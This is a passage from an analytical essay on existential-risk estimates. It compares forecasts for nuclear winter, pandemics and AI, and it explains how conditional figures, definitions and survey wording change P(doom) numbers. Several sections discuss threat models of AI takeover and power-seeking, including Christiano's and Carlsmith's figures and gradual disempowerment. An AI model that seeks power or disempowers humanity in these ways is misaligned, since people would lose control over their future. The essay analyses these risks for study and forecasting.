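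Scientists disagree about how much smoke would get that high. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts two studies. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder results. Their paper, *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, deals with a regional war, so it bears more directly on Xia's India-Pakistan estimate than on the Russia-United States one.

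Xia's figures amount to at least 25% and 63% of today's world population. If they are right, even a war between India and Pakistan could pass the XPT's 10% threshold for a catastrophe. If Reisner's group is right, such a war might kill many millions without coming near that threshold.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still uses scenarios ranging from 5 million tonnes of soot for a regional war to 150 million for a global one. It finds that extra ultraviolet radiation after the regional war would cause thousands of deaths, a tiny number compared with the deaths in any famine that killed billions. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee concluded that uncertainty accumulates from one stage to the next and is greatest for the fires and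 their smoke and for the human response to the damage. The National Academies recommended projects to compare the competing models. Committee members also wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

XPT participants were similarly divided. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. One team suspected that campaigning for arms control had influenced the research, but admitted that frightening results could equally have turned scientists into campaigners. Many participants thought that without a severe nuclear winter, killing more than 10% of humanity would take a large number of weapons aimed at cities. On extinction, they pointed out that a war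 between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would target remote Pacific islands.

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe but seven times their figure for extinction. It suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because a dispute over whether billions of people would starve should also affect the catastrophe figure, which has a threshold of only 800 million deaths. The groups may also have disagreed about whether the famine's survivors would die out later.

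Better evidence on nuclear winter could reverse the ranking at the 10% threshold. The superforecasters put the risk of nuclear catastrophe at 4%. If nuclear winter accounts for more than 47% of that risk, ruling it out would put AI first for catastrophe as well as for extinction. Nuclear war would rank first for extinction only if about 9.5% of nuclear catastrophes left fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is five times the share that the superforecasters' medians imply. Even a famine that killed five billion people would not count as extinction by this definition, because three billion would survive.

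## Collapse and loss of control without extinction

Whether a famine that left three billion survivors was an existential catastrophe would depend on what they managed to rebuild. AI could ruin the future without extinction mainly through disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future, which need not kill many people.

An estimate of existential catastrophe includes outcomes that an estimate of extinction leaves out. For AI, these are mostly outcomes in which people survive but lose control. For nuclear war and pandemics, they are mostly collapses from which civilization never recovers. There is no reason to expect these outcomes to add the same amount of risk for each hazard, so no single factor converts extinction risk into existential risk for all of them.

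### Christiano's breakdown

In his 2023 post, Christiano gave separate probabilities for AI takeover, for most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI, and for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. Some of these overlap, but he gave enough detail to divide the total into four non-overlapping outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
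| AI takes over and most humans do not die within ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Some other irreversible failure, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The first and third rows, in which most humans die, add up to 20%. By "most" Christiano meant more than half, so his probability of extinction within those ten years is at most 20% and may be well below it. His probability of an irreversibly bad future is at least 2.3 times his probability of mass death. He explained that the world seems fairly robust against extinction, but that no comparable feedback would correct its course after a takeover.

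He warned that the figures have "0.5 significant figures" and that on another day he might say 33% or 66% instead of 50%. The second row is therefore better evidence that he took the possibility of survival under AI rule seriously than that he thought it exactly as likely as mass death.

### The follow-up to the XPT

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT produced the forecasts of 20% from a concerned group and 0.12% from a sceptical one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines the existential catastrophe being forecast as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. A collapse was unrecoverable if the world's annual output stayed below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or its population stayed below one million, for at least a million years starting before 2100.

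An AI takeover that left people alive in a growing economy would not count. One concerned participant cut a forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't immediately kill everyone, and estimated the chance of a takeover without extinction at about 10%. The participant did not cite a higher chance of people staying in control as a reason for the cut.

One reader of the results estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI takeover, because AI systems in power would probably expand the economy and keep some people alive. A member of the research team replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but had struggled to write satisfactory rules for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred.

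At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also ran a survey on a wider range of outcomes by 2100. It measured well-being by the average score from 0 to 10 that people in the median country give their own lives, which was about 5.7 in 2020–22. The first row below is the sum of the medians for three questions, on deliberate human misuse of AI, deliberate action by AI, and accidents.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
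|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| AI halves the population without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of the above, asked as one question | 35% | 7.6% |
| Powerful AI in wide use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |

The concerned group's extinction figure is more than 200 times the sceptics'. But the medians for the three bad outcomes with survivors add up to 8% in the concerned group and 7.5% among the sceptics. Counting all the bad outcomes instead of extinction alone multiplies the concerned group's figure by about 2.3 and the sceptics' by more than 100.

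Adding medians is a rough method, and in the concerned group it gives 23.5% for the whole list instead of the 35% the group reported. With only 11 people in each group, the near-agreement on outcomes with survivors could also be partly luck. The contrast with extinction is far too large for either problem to explain.

The survey didn't require the bad outcomes to last, though, so the sceptics' 7.6% is not an estimate of existential catastrophe. A population that halved in 2080 could recover by 2200. Some sceptics thought AI might contribute to a major collapse through wars or economic disasters, but that humanity would then recover and either control AI or not build it again.

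In a separate question, both groups forecast the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, and the other group's was 1%. The 32% is hard to reconcile with the table, where the concerned group's figures for extinction and a halved population add up to only 20.5%. Its forecasts of disasters with survivors are probably less reliable than its forecasts of extinction, which was the project's main topic.

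The researchers came closest to measuring disempowerment by asking when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

The concerned group's date implies about a 50% or greater chance of displacement by 2045, while the group gave extinction or collapse by 2100 a 20% chance. Combining medians is again only approximate, but this leaves about 30 percentage points for futures in which AI is in charge and neither extinction nor collapse has happened. Some participants did not think displacement was necessarily bad, and the question also covered people choosing to rely on AI advisers. Those 30 points could therefore include both prosperity under trusted AI systems and permanent subjection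 to hostile ones.

### Gradual disempowerment

Later work has also described how people could lose control without the seizure of power that "takeover" may suggest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which the share of income paid for human labour falls towards zero. People might still become richer through investments, government payments or a basic income, but AI systems would make more and more of the economic decisions, and markets would increasingly serve activities driven by AI. Eventually, almost all economic activity might go into projects that meant nothing to people, such as vast computing facilities for calculations they couldn't understand.

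Standard statistics would show an economic boom, and living standards could stay at or above today's. *Gradual Disempowerment* still calls the outcome an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards its own ends. Such a world could not meet the follow-up's definition of collapse, because its population and output would be high, and it might even appear as a success in the last row of the follow-up's survey.

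It is difficult to decide whether people have lost control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human influence as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score at one moment counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. They might keep their parliaments and their legal right to overrule AI systems but have no practical way to use that right.

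The score depends on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests they serve. It also doesn't show how influence is shared among people. If a few hundred people controlled all the AI systems and nobody else had any say, humans would still be in control in one sense, but nearly everyone would be disempowered.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. In one version, AI systems end up running society without people ever challenging them.

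This assumption greatly affects the probability, because a slow process gives people many chances to stop it. For example, governments could tax or restrict AI-run businesses, and voters could replace governments that refused. But if people lose economic and political influence together, a reform that would be easy in the first decade could be impossible in the fourth. Someone estimating the risk would need to know both how quickly people notice the problem and how quickly they lose the power to fix it.

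### What a P(doom) figure counts

People use "P(doom)" for all of these outcomes, from human extinction to prosperity without control. Lists of such figures usually give Christiano's as 50%, rounded up from 46%. In more than half of that 46%, most people survive the first ten years.

Other figures on the same lists refer to quite different things. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, without specifying an outcome. A year later, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Listed together, these figures make Amodei look more worried than Hubinger, but the two could hold the same views, because Hubinger's figure covers a narrower outcome and a short period.

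The figure of 10–90% beside the name of Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the range of opinions he thought reasonable, not his own estimate. In 2022, Karnofsky considered a scenario in which transformative AI arrived very soon, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a probability of about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Extinction by 2050 therefore accounts for at least three-quarters of his doom figure. For Christiano, extinction within ten years of powerful AI can account for at most 20 points of his 46%, or 43%. Christiano's P(doom) is almost four times Buterin's, but his probability of extinction within those ten years can't be much more than twice Buterin's 9%.

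### What would make a collapse unrecoverable

A nuclear war or pandemic could destroy governments, trade and industry without killing everyone. For the collapse to be permanent, something would have to stop every later generation from rebuilding. The survivors might be too few to found a lasting population, or they might be unable to farm in a damaged climate. They might also return to farming but never rebuild industry.

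The follow-up's population threshold shows how hard it would be for a collapse to count as permanent. If 10,000 survivors increased by 0.1% a year, they would number more than a million after about 4,600 years. At 0.01% a year, this would take about 46,000 years. An obstacle that kept the population below a million for a million years would have to last far longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

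The output threshold of $1 trillion is much easier to meet than the population threshold. Half a billion farmers who each produced $1,000 of goods a year would have a combined output of $0.5 trillion. If they never industrialised, their world would count as an unrecoverable collapse even though its population was 500 times the population threshold. One sceptic nevertheless lowered a forecast from 0.3% to 0.2% after calculating that output below $1 trillion would mean the death of at least about 85% of the present population.

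History gives good reasons to expect survivors to rebuild at least a farming society. People began farming independently in several parts of the world and invented writing independently more than once. Survivors would have plenty of time, as well as advantages the first farmers lacked, including crops and animals bred over thousands of years, books, and refined metal in the ruins of cities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites Rodriguez's argument that a permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

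The case for a return to industry is weaker. Industrialisation has started unaided only once, in one region, and spread from there. It relied on coal close to the surface, much of which people have since burned. Survivors might use charcoal, water power or scrap metal instead, but nobody has shown that a society can industrialise that way.

### Recovery as a chain of steps

One way to put a number on recovery is to divide it into steps and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. As an illustration, suppose that survivors have a 99% chance of founding a lasting population, then a 98% chance of farming again, a 95% chance of rebuilding cities and states, and a 90% chance of industrialising. The chance of completing all four steps is

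R = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 83%,

so about 17% of such collapses would be permanent. More than half of that comes from the last step. Someone who doesn't think industry is necessary for a good future would stop after the third and get about 8%.

A chain like this can easily exaggerate the danger, because it treats each step as a single attempt. If farming fails in one valley, people can try again elsewhere or a thousand years later. Only extinction or a permanent change in the environment would end the attempts. If each attempt to industrialise had a 50% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 0.1%. Independence is a strong assumption, since a shortage of coal would affect every attempt.

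With enough attempts, the question becomes whether recovery comes before some other disaster kills the survivors. If extinction has a constant rate μ and recovery a constant rate ρ, the chance that extinction comes first is

μ/(μ + ρ).

Ord's estimate of extinction risk from natural hazards, 1 in 10,000 per century, is about one in a million per year. If recovery takes 10,000 years on average, that rate implies about a 1% chance of extinction before recovery. The upper bound of 1 in 87,000 per year from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall raises the chance to about 10%. A small population confined to one region would probably face a higher annual risk than either estimate, at least at first.

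Even a full recovery might not last. Bostrom's classification of existential risks includes recurrent collapse as well as unrecovered collapse, because a civilisation that rebuilds will probably reinvent the weapons that destroyed the last one. Let c be the chance that each rebuilt civilisation collapses again before it reaches lasting safety, and R the chance of recovery after each collapse. After the first collapse, the chance of never reaching safety is

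(1 − R)/(1 − Rc).

If R is 90% and c is 10%, this comes to 11%, barely more than the 10% chance that the first recovery fails. If c is 50%, it rises to 18%. Repeated collapse therefore adds little unless each new civilisation is in great danger. The formula also assumes that survivors recover equally well each time, although each collapse and recovery might leave them with less fuel that is easy to reach.

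### How much each cause gains

Once there is an estimate of recovery, the existential risk from a nuclear war or pandemic is

P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(collapse without extinction) × (1 − R).

The XPT had no question about collapse. The next table uses the purely illustrative assumption that a quarter of the catastrophes in the superforecasters' forecasts would cause civilisation to collapse without extinction. The last two columns show the existential risk if 1% or 10% of those collapses are permanent, and its ratio to the extinction figure.

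| Cause, by 2100 | Extinction | Collapse without extinction | Existential risk, 1% permanent | Existential risk, 10% permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 1% | 0.084% (1.1 times) | 0.17% (2.4 times) |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.012% (1.2 times) | 0.03% (3 times) |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.25% | 0.0043% (2.4 times) | 0.027% (15 times) |

Natural pandemics have the largest factors because their extinction figure is so low. Most of their existential risk would come from collapse, so the total depends heavily on a probability of recovery that nobody can measure. A quarter is probably too high a share for pandemics, because they leave buildings and machines intact.

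Applying Christiano's factor of 2.3 to the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction from AI would give about a 0.87% risk of existential catastrophe. By their estimates, AI is about five times as large an extinction risk as nuclear war. For existential catastrophe, AI would still be about five times as large a risk if 10% of nuclear collapses were permanent, but about ten times as large if only 1% were. Applying Christiano's factor to people who disagree with him about AI is a large assumption. The right factor for doubters could be much higher, since extinction makes up a tiny part of the bad outcomes that the sceptics in the follow-up expect from AI.

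### Disagreement about humanity's potential

All these calculations depend on agreement about which outcomes ruin the future. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that people can't agree on this, because definitions such as Ord's rely on "humanity's long-term potential" and people disagree about what that potential is. Someone who hopes for space settlement and radically improved human bodies may see a permanent return to life without industry as the loss of nearly everything, while someone who values equality or freedom may not see it as a catastrophe.

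Bostrom's version is more explicit about its values. Under it, humanity can fulfil its potential only if it reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that a sustainable and fair society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. They doubt that many people would put such a society in the same category as extinction through nuclear war.

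Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then decide together, in a "Long Reflection", what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order is wrong, because nobody can tell whether existential risk is low without first deciding which futures would be existential catastrophes.

They also object that the definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat. The definitions don't specify how much potential must be lost, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. The follow-up supports this objection, since its researchers wrote rules for extinction and collapse but gave up on writing them for dystopia. Even their rules for collapse included a value judgement, because the output threshold counts a permanent world of half a billion farmers as a catastrophe.

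Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of how extinction and global catastrophes might happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having. They suggest that some researchers may prefer to study only extinction. This would make figures easier to compare, but it would leave out outcomes that almost everyone would consider nearly as bad, such as a totalitarian government using AI to make rebellion impossible forever.

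Leaving such outcomes out would also distort comparisons between causes. On Christiano's figures, counting only mass death removes more than half of the risk associated with AI. If 1% of nuclear collapses are permanent, counting only extinction removes about an eighth of the existential risk from nuclear war. Excluding the other outcomes for simplicity would then make AI look less dangerous relative to nuclear war than the same estimators believe it is.

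Cremer and Kemp suggest that it may be easier to list dystopias that most moral views would reject than to agree on humanity's potential. Forecasters could give a separate probability for each item on such a list, and readers could add up the ones they care about. A permanent global tyranny would be easy to include, but AI rule over a contented population would be much harder, since Christiano thinks that even a takeover "may not even be an objectively terrible future", although he expects it to be bad on average. Two forecasters who agreed completely about what AI will do could still differ by tens of percentage points on existential risk if only one of them counted such rule as a catastrophe.

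## Conditional and unconditional probabilities

Christiano's 46% is conditional on somebody building powerful AI and covers the ten years after that. Ord's 10% for unaligned AI is unconditional, so it includes the chance that nobody builds such a system within the hundred years. A conditional probability can be several times as large as the unconditional one the same person would give.

The law of total probability connects the two. Let A mean that advanced AI arrives within the time horizon, and C that AI causes a catastrophe within it. Then

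P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(C | no A),

where the vertical bar means "given". The last term covers harm from weaker AI, which the single-transition model set to zero. Suppose that advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and that AI causes extinction by then with a probability of 2% if it arrives and 0.2% if it doesn't. The unconditional risk is 1% + 0.1%, or 1.1%.

For nuclear war the last term really is zero, because nuclear weapons can't cause extinction through war unless there is a war:

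P(extinction) = P(war) × P(extinction | war).

The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.074%. If the chance of any nuclear war by 2100 were 40%, an illustrative figure, the chance of extinction given a war would be 0.185%. Given a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the chance of extinction is about 2%, based on the superforecasters' medians.

### A conditional AI figure beside an unconditional nuclear one

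Comparing the 2% risk of extinction if advanced AI arrives with the 0.074% risk from nuclear weapons makes AI look 27 times as dangerous, although the unconditional AI risk of 1.1% is only 15 times the nuclear risk. The nuclear figure accounts for the chance that there is no war, but the 2% figure doesn't account for the chance that advanced AI never arrives. The error grows as arrival becomes less likely. At a 10% chance of arrival, the unconditional AI risk is 0.38%, or five times the nuclear risk, but the conditional comparison still gives a ratio of 27.

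The opposite mistake is to compare the unconditional 1.1% for AI with the 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurs, ends in extinction. That comparison makes nuclear war look nearly twice as dangerous as AI.

The writer's comparison of the 0.074% with the 2% could be reasonable for judging which technology is more dangerous to possess. Nuclear weapons already exist, so the 0.074% is also conditional on people having the technology. The periods still differ, because advanced AI that arrives in 2070 has only thirty years to cause extinction by 2100. The comparison also doesn't show which technology is more likely to cause extinction this century.

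### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, published a longer chain of conditions in April 2021. In the revised version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe. His argument concerns systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or military strategy.

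He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last two columns below follow from his numbers.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far are true | Risk of catastrophe if they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 100% | 5.1% |
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
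| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith could therefore have reported 5%, 8%, 10%, 25% or 38% without changing any of his estimates. Only the 5% is comparable with an unconditional figure for nuclear war, and only if that figure covers the same outcome and the same fifty years.

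The third column can also mislead. Hadshar compares the 14% for Carlsmith's first four premises with the XPT's forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. But premise 4 requires only a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

Carlsmith tested whether the number of premises affected his answer by writing a three-premise version of the argument. He gave a 65% chance that the systems would be possible, 35% that safety would be much harder, and 20% that catastrophe would follow, which again comes to about 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in premise 3 because it doesn't assume strong incentives. Given his 80% probability of strong incentives, the law of total probability implies he would give premise 3 a 15% chance without them, since 0.8 × 40% +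 0.2 × 15% = 35%. The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that the 5% is robust, because he deliberately made them consistent.

Carlsmith named two reasons why such a chain may understate the risk. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so each added premise tends to lower the total. Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the structure itself biases readers towards low estimates, because it asks how the world might fall into catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This is a fair objection to how people fill in a chain, but the multiplication is still valid if the conditional probabilities are right. Carlsmith's own total ranged from about 1% with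 low inputs to about 40% with high ones.

In May 2022, he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Certainty about premises 1 and 2 would raise it only to 9.9% if the other premises kept their probabilities, so shorter timelines alone don't explain the change. He had probably also become more worried about a later premise or about routes outside the chain.

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) describes a project in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's premises. They gave the whole argument a 1% chance of being true, and gave 25%, 5% and 40% to premises 4, 5 and 6. Those three numbers multiply to 0.5%, and the other three premises can only lower the product, so the 1% can't be the product of the group's answers. This is probably because combining forecasts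 premise by premise gives a different result from combining the forecasters' totals. Asking a group for its conditional risk directly is therefore more reliable than dividing one of its published figures by another.

Good Judgment did ask one such question. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. This is higher than the 1% partly because it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe.

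### The XPT's conditional questions

Hadshar also reports a post-tournament survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked XPT participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. The institute defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. The first row below gives the tournament forecasts of only those participants who later answered the survey, so it differs from the 0.38% and 3% for all participants.

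| Median probability | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' figure more than quadruples when the condition is added, and the experts' figure triples. Part of the thirteenfold rise from 0.225% to 3% comes from extending the time horizon by a century.

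The wording also changed. Participants in the tournament gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The later survey asked only for "the probability of human extinction", without specifying a cause or population threshold. Read literally, this includes extinction through nuclear war or a pandemic, even if AGI is harmless.

How much this matters depends on how large the other risks are. The superforecasters' separate medians for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to only about 0.09%. Adding that to 0.225% gives 0.32%, so conditioning on AGI would still triple the risk. But when the organisers asked directly about extinction from any cause by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 1%, the same as their answer given AGI, so on that comparison the condition doesn't raise the risk. Many respondents probably took the later question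 to be about AI, as Hadshar's table does, but we can't confirm this from the medians.

The law of total probability offers another check. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that in the same survey superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and AI experts 20%. If the conditional answers refer to AI, the experts' figures give

2% = 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × x,

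so x, their risk if AGI has not arrived by 2070, is 1%. For superforecasters it is about 0.11%. Both are believable, since AGI could still arrive between 2070 and 2100.

The check fails with a different forecast of arrival. In the tournament itself, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, and a 74.8% chance by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives 42% by 2070. Multiplying that by 1% gives 0.42%, which is more than the 0.225% it is supposed to be part of. The survey evidently used a stricter definition of AGI than forecasters expected Bostrom to apply. A conditional risk can only be multiplied by a probability of arrival that uses the same definition.

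The participants also answered for transformative AI, which the institute defined by world output in some year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%. Experts gave this a 15% chance of happening by 2070, lower than their estimate for AGI. If it happened, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 3%. That figure may be low, despite the more dramatic condition, because an AI that killed everyone quickly might do so before any year of such growth, so assuming one may rule out some of the worst cases.

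The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and many respondents answered after ChatGPT's release. The institute did not pay for accuracy or have respondents discuss their answers. The tournament forecasts in the top row were made earlier and under different rules, so the rise is a rough measure of how much the condition matters.

### How hard people will try

An estimate can depend on conditions that the question doesn't state, such as how much effort people will put into reducing the risk. Ord's published estimate of 1 in 6 for the total risk allows for greater efforts. In *The Precipice*, he compares humanity's situation to approaching a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thinks people will remove one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, this suggests a total risk of about 1 in 3 under business as usual.

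McAleese describes Ord's 10% for AI as conditional on humanity investing significant effort. This is slightly wrong, because Ord averages over what people may do, including the chance that they do too little. If he thought a serious response was 80% likely and put the total risk without one at 1 in 3, the total risk with one would be 12.5%, because 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 33.3% = 16.7%. Ord didn't split his total in this way. His Russian roulette comparison applies to all hazards together, so it gives no reason to double the AI figure in particular. If he expects people to respond more strongly to AI than to pandemics, the gap between those two risks would be wider under business as usual than in his table.

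Other researchers make their estimates conditional on business as usual. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to the study's own summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or had intangible effects on the scale of civilisation. This low threshold probably explains more of the difference from Ord's 10% for a century than the condition does, so the comparison doesn't show that opinion has become vastly more pessimistic. Even if the thresholds matched, the study's estimates would assume no new effort to reduce the risk, while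 Ord's assumes a good deal.

### The wording of surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports results for four questions from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Small changes in wording altered the condition, the cause or the time horizon. Three of the questions concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which the table shortens to "extinction or disempowerment". The other asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point.

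| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", given HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

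Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, because the researchers randomly gave each person only one of the three extinction questions. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Some people may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI, and estimated only the chance that this would end in extinction or disempowerment.

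The HLMI question had the lowest mean of the four, which is even stranger. It assumes that very advanced AI will exist, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction, both of which should raise the answer. The same people answered both kinds of question. The most likely cause is the question's format, because respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and so saw the good outcomes as well as the bad. If format can nearly halve a mean, a gap of that size between two surveys is poor evidence that their respondents disagree.

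Two of the questions about extinction or disempowerment have no date. People who believe advanced AI is possible usually think someone will eventually build it, so an undated probability is close to a conditional one. It is therefore a poor match for a nuclear estimate that ends in 2100. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, concludes more cautiously from the dated version that if the median researcher puts the risk within a hundred years at 5%, the risk over all time is presumably at least 5%.

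AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the October 2025 FAQ still lists the results as coming soon. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event an adapted version of the undated question, with the condition "unimpeded" added in brackets. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The added word may explain some of the gap, but so may the two years between the surveys, the use of answer ranges instead of free numbers, and the audience's self-selection.

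### What changes as advanced AI becomes more likely

The conditional and unconditional figures get closer as the arrival of advanced AI becomes more likely. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the extinction risk from AI by 2100 is 2% with advanced AI and 0.2% without it, and compares the resulting unconditional risk with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

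| Chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100 | Unconditional AI risk | Conditional risk divided by unconditional | Unconditional AI risk divided by nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38% | 5.3 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.8 | 15 |
| 80% | 1.64% | 1.2 | 22 |
| 95% | 1.91% | 1.05 | 26 |

Confusing conditional and unconditional figures is a serious error if the chance of AGI by 2100 is 10%, but it hardly matters if the chance is 95%. The 80% row is closest to the median view on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, where superforecasters and experts gave the same chance of AGI by 2100.

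If the 60% chance of AGI by 2065 implied by the experts' dates replaces the earlier 13% and 20% for arrival by 2070, and the conditional risks stay the same, the XPT superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI by 2100 rises from 0.225% to about 0.64%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 4%. The superforecasters' AI figure goes from three times their nuclear figure to nearly nine times. This calculation probably overestimates the change, because the panel's AGI only has to match good professionals at non-physical work, while the XPT survey's AGI could replace human labour completely. It also assumes that earlier arrival doesn't make AI more dangerous, which is doubtful if safety research needs time.

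Conditioning on rapid AI progress can change the estimates for other risks too. The panel's 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is conditional on rapid progress, while the XPT nuclear experts' 8% is an average over every pace of AI progress. Rapid progress might make nuclear war more likely by unsettling the balance between nuclear powers, or less likely by improving early warning. A fair comparison therefore needs a nuclear forecast that is also conditional on rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports only a total under that condition, a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause.

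The distinction still matters over short periods, since someone nearly certain that advanced AI will arrive by 2100 may think it at most 50% likely by the end of next year. It also applies to conditions other than the arrival of advanced AI. Carlsmith's 25% assumes that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Someone who is now certain that AI able to seek power will exist, and that companies will want to build it, still has to multiply the 25% by the chance that safe systems are that much harder to build, which Carlsmith put at 40%.

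## Overlapping causes and totals that do not add up

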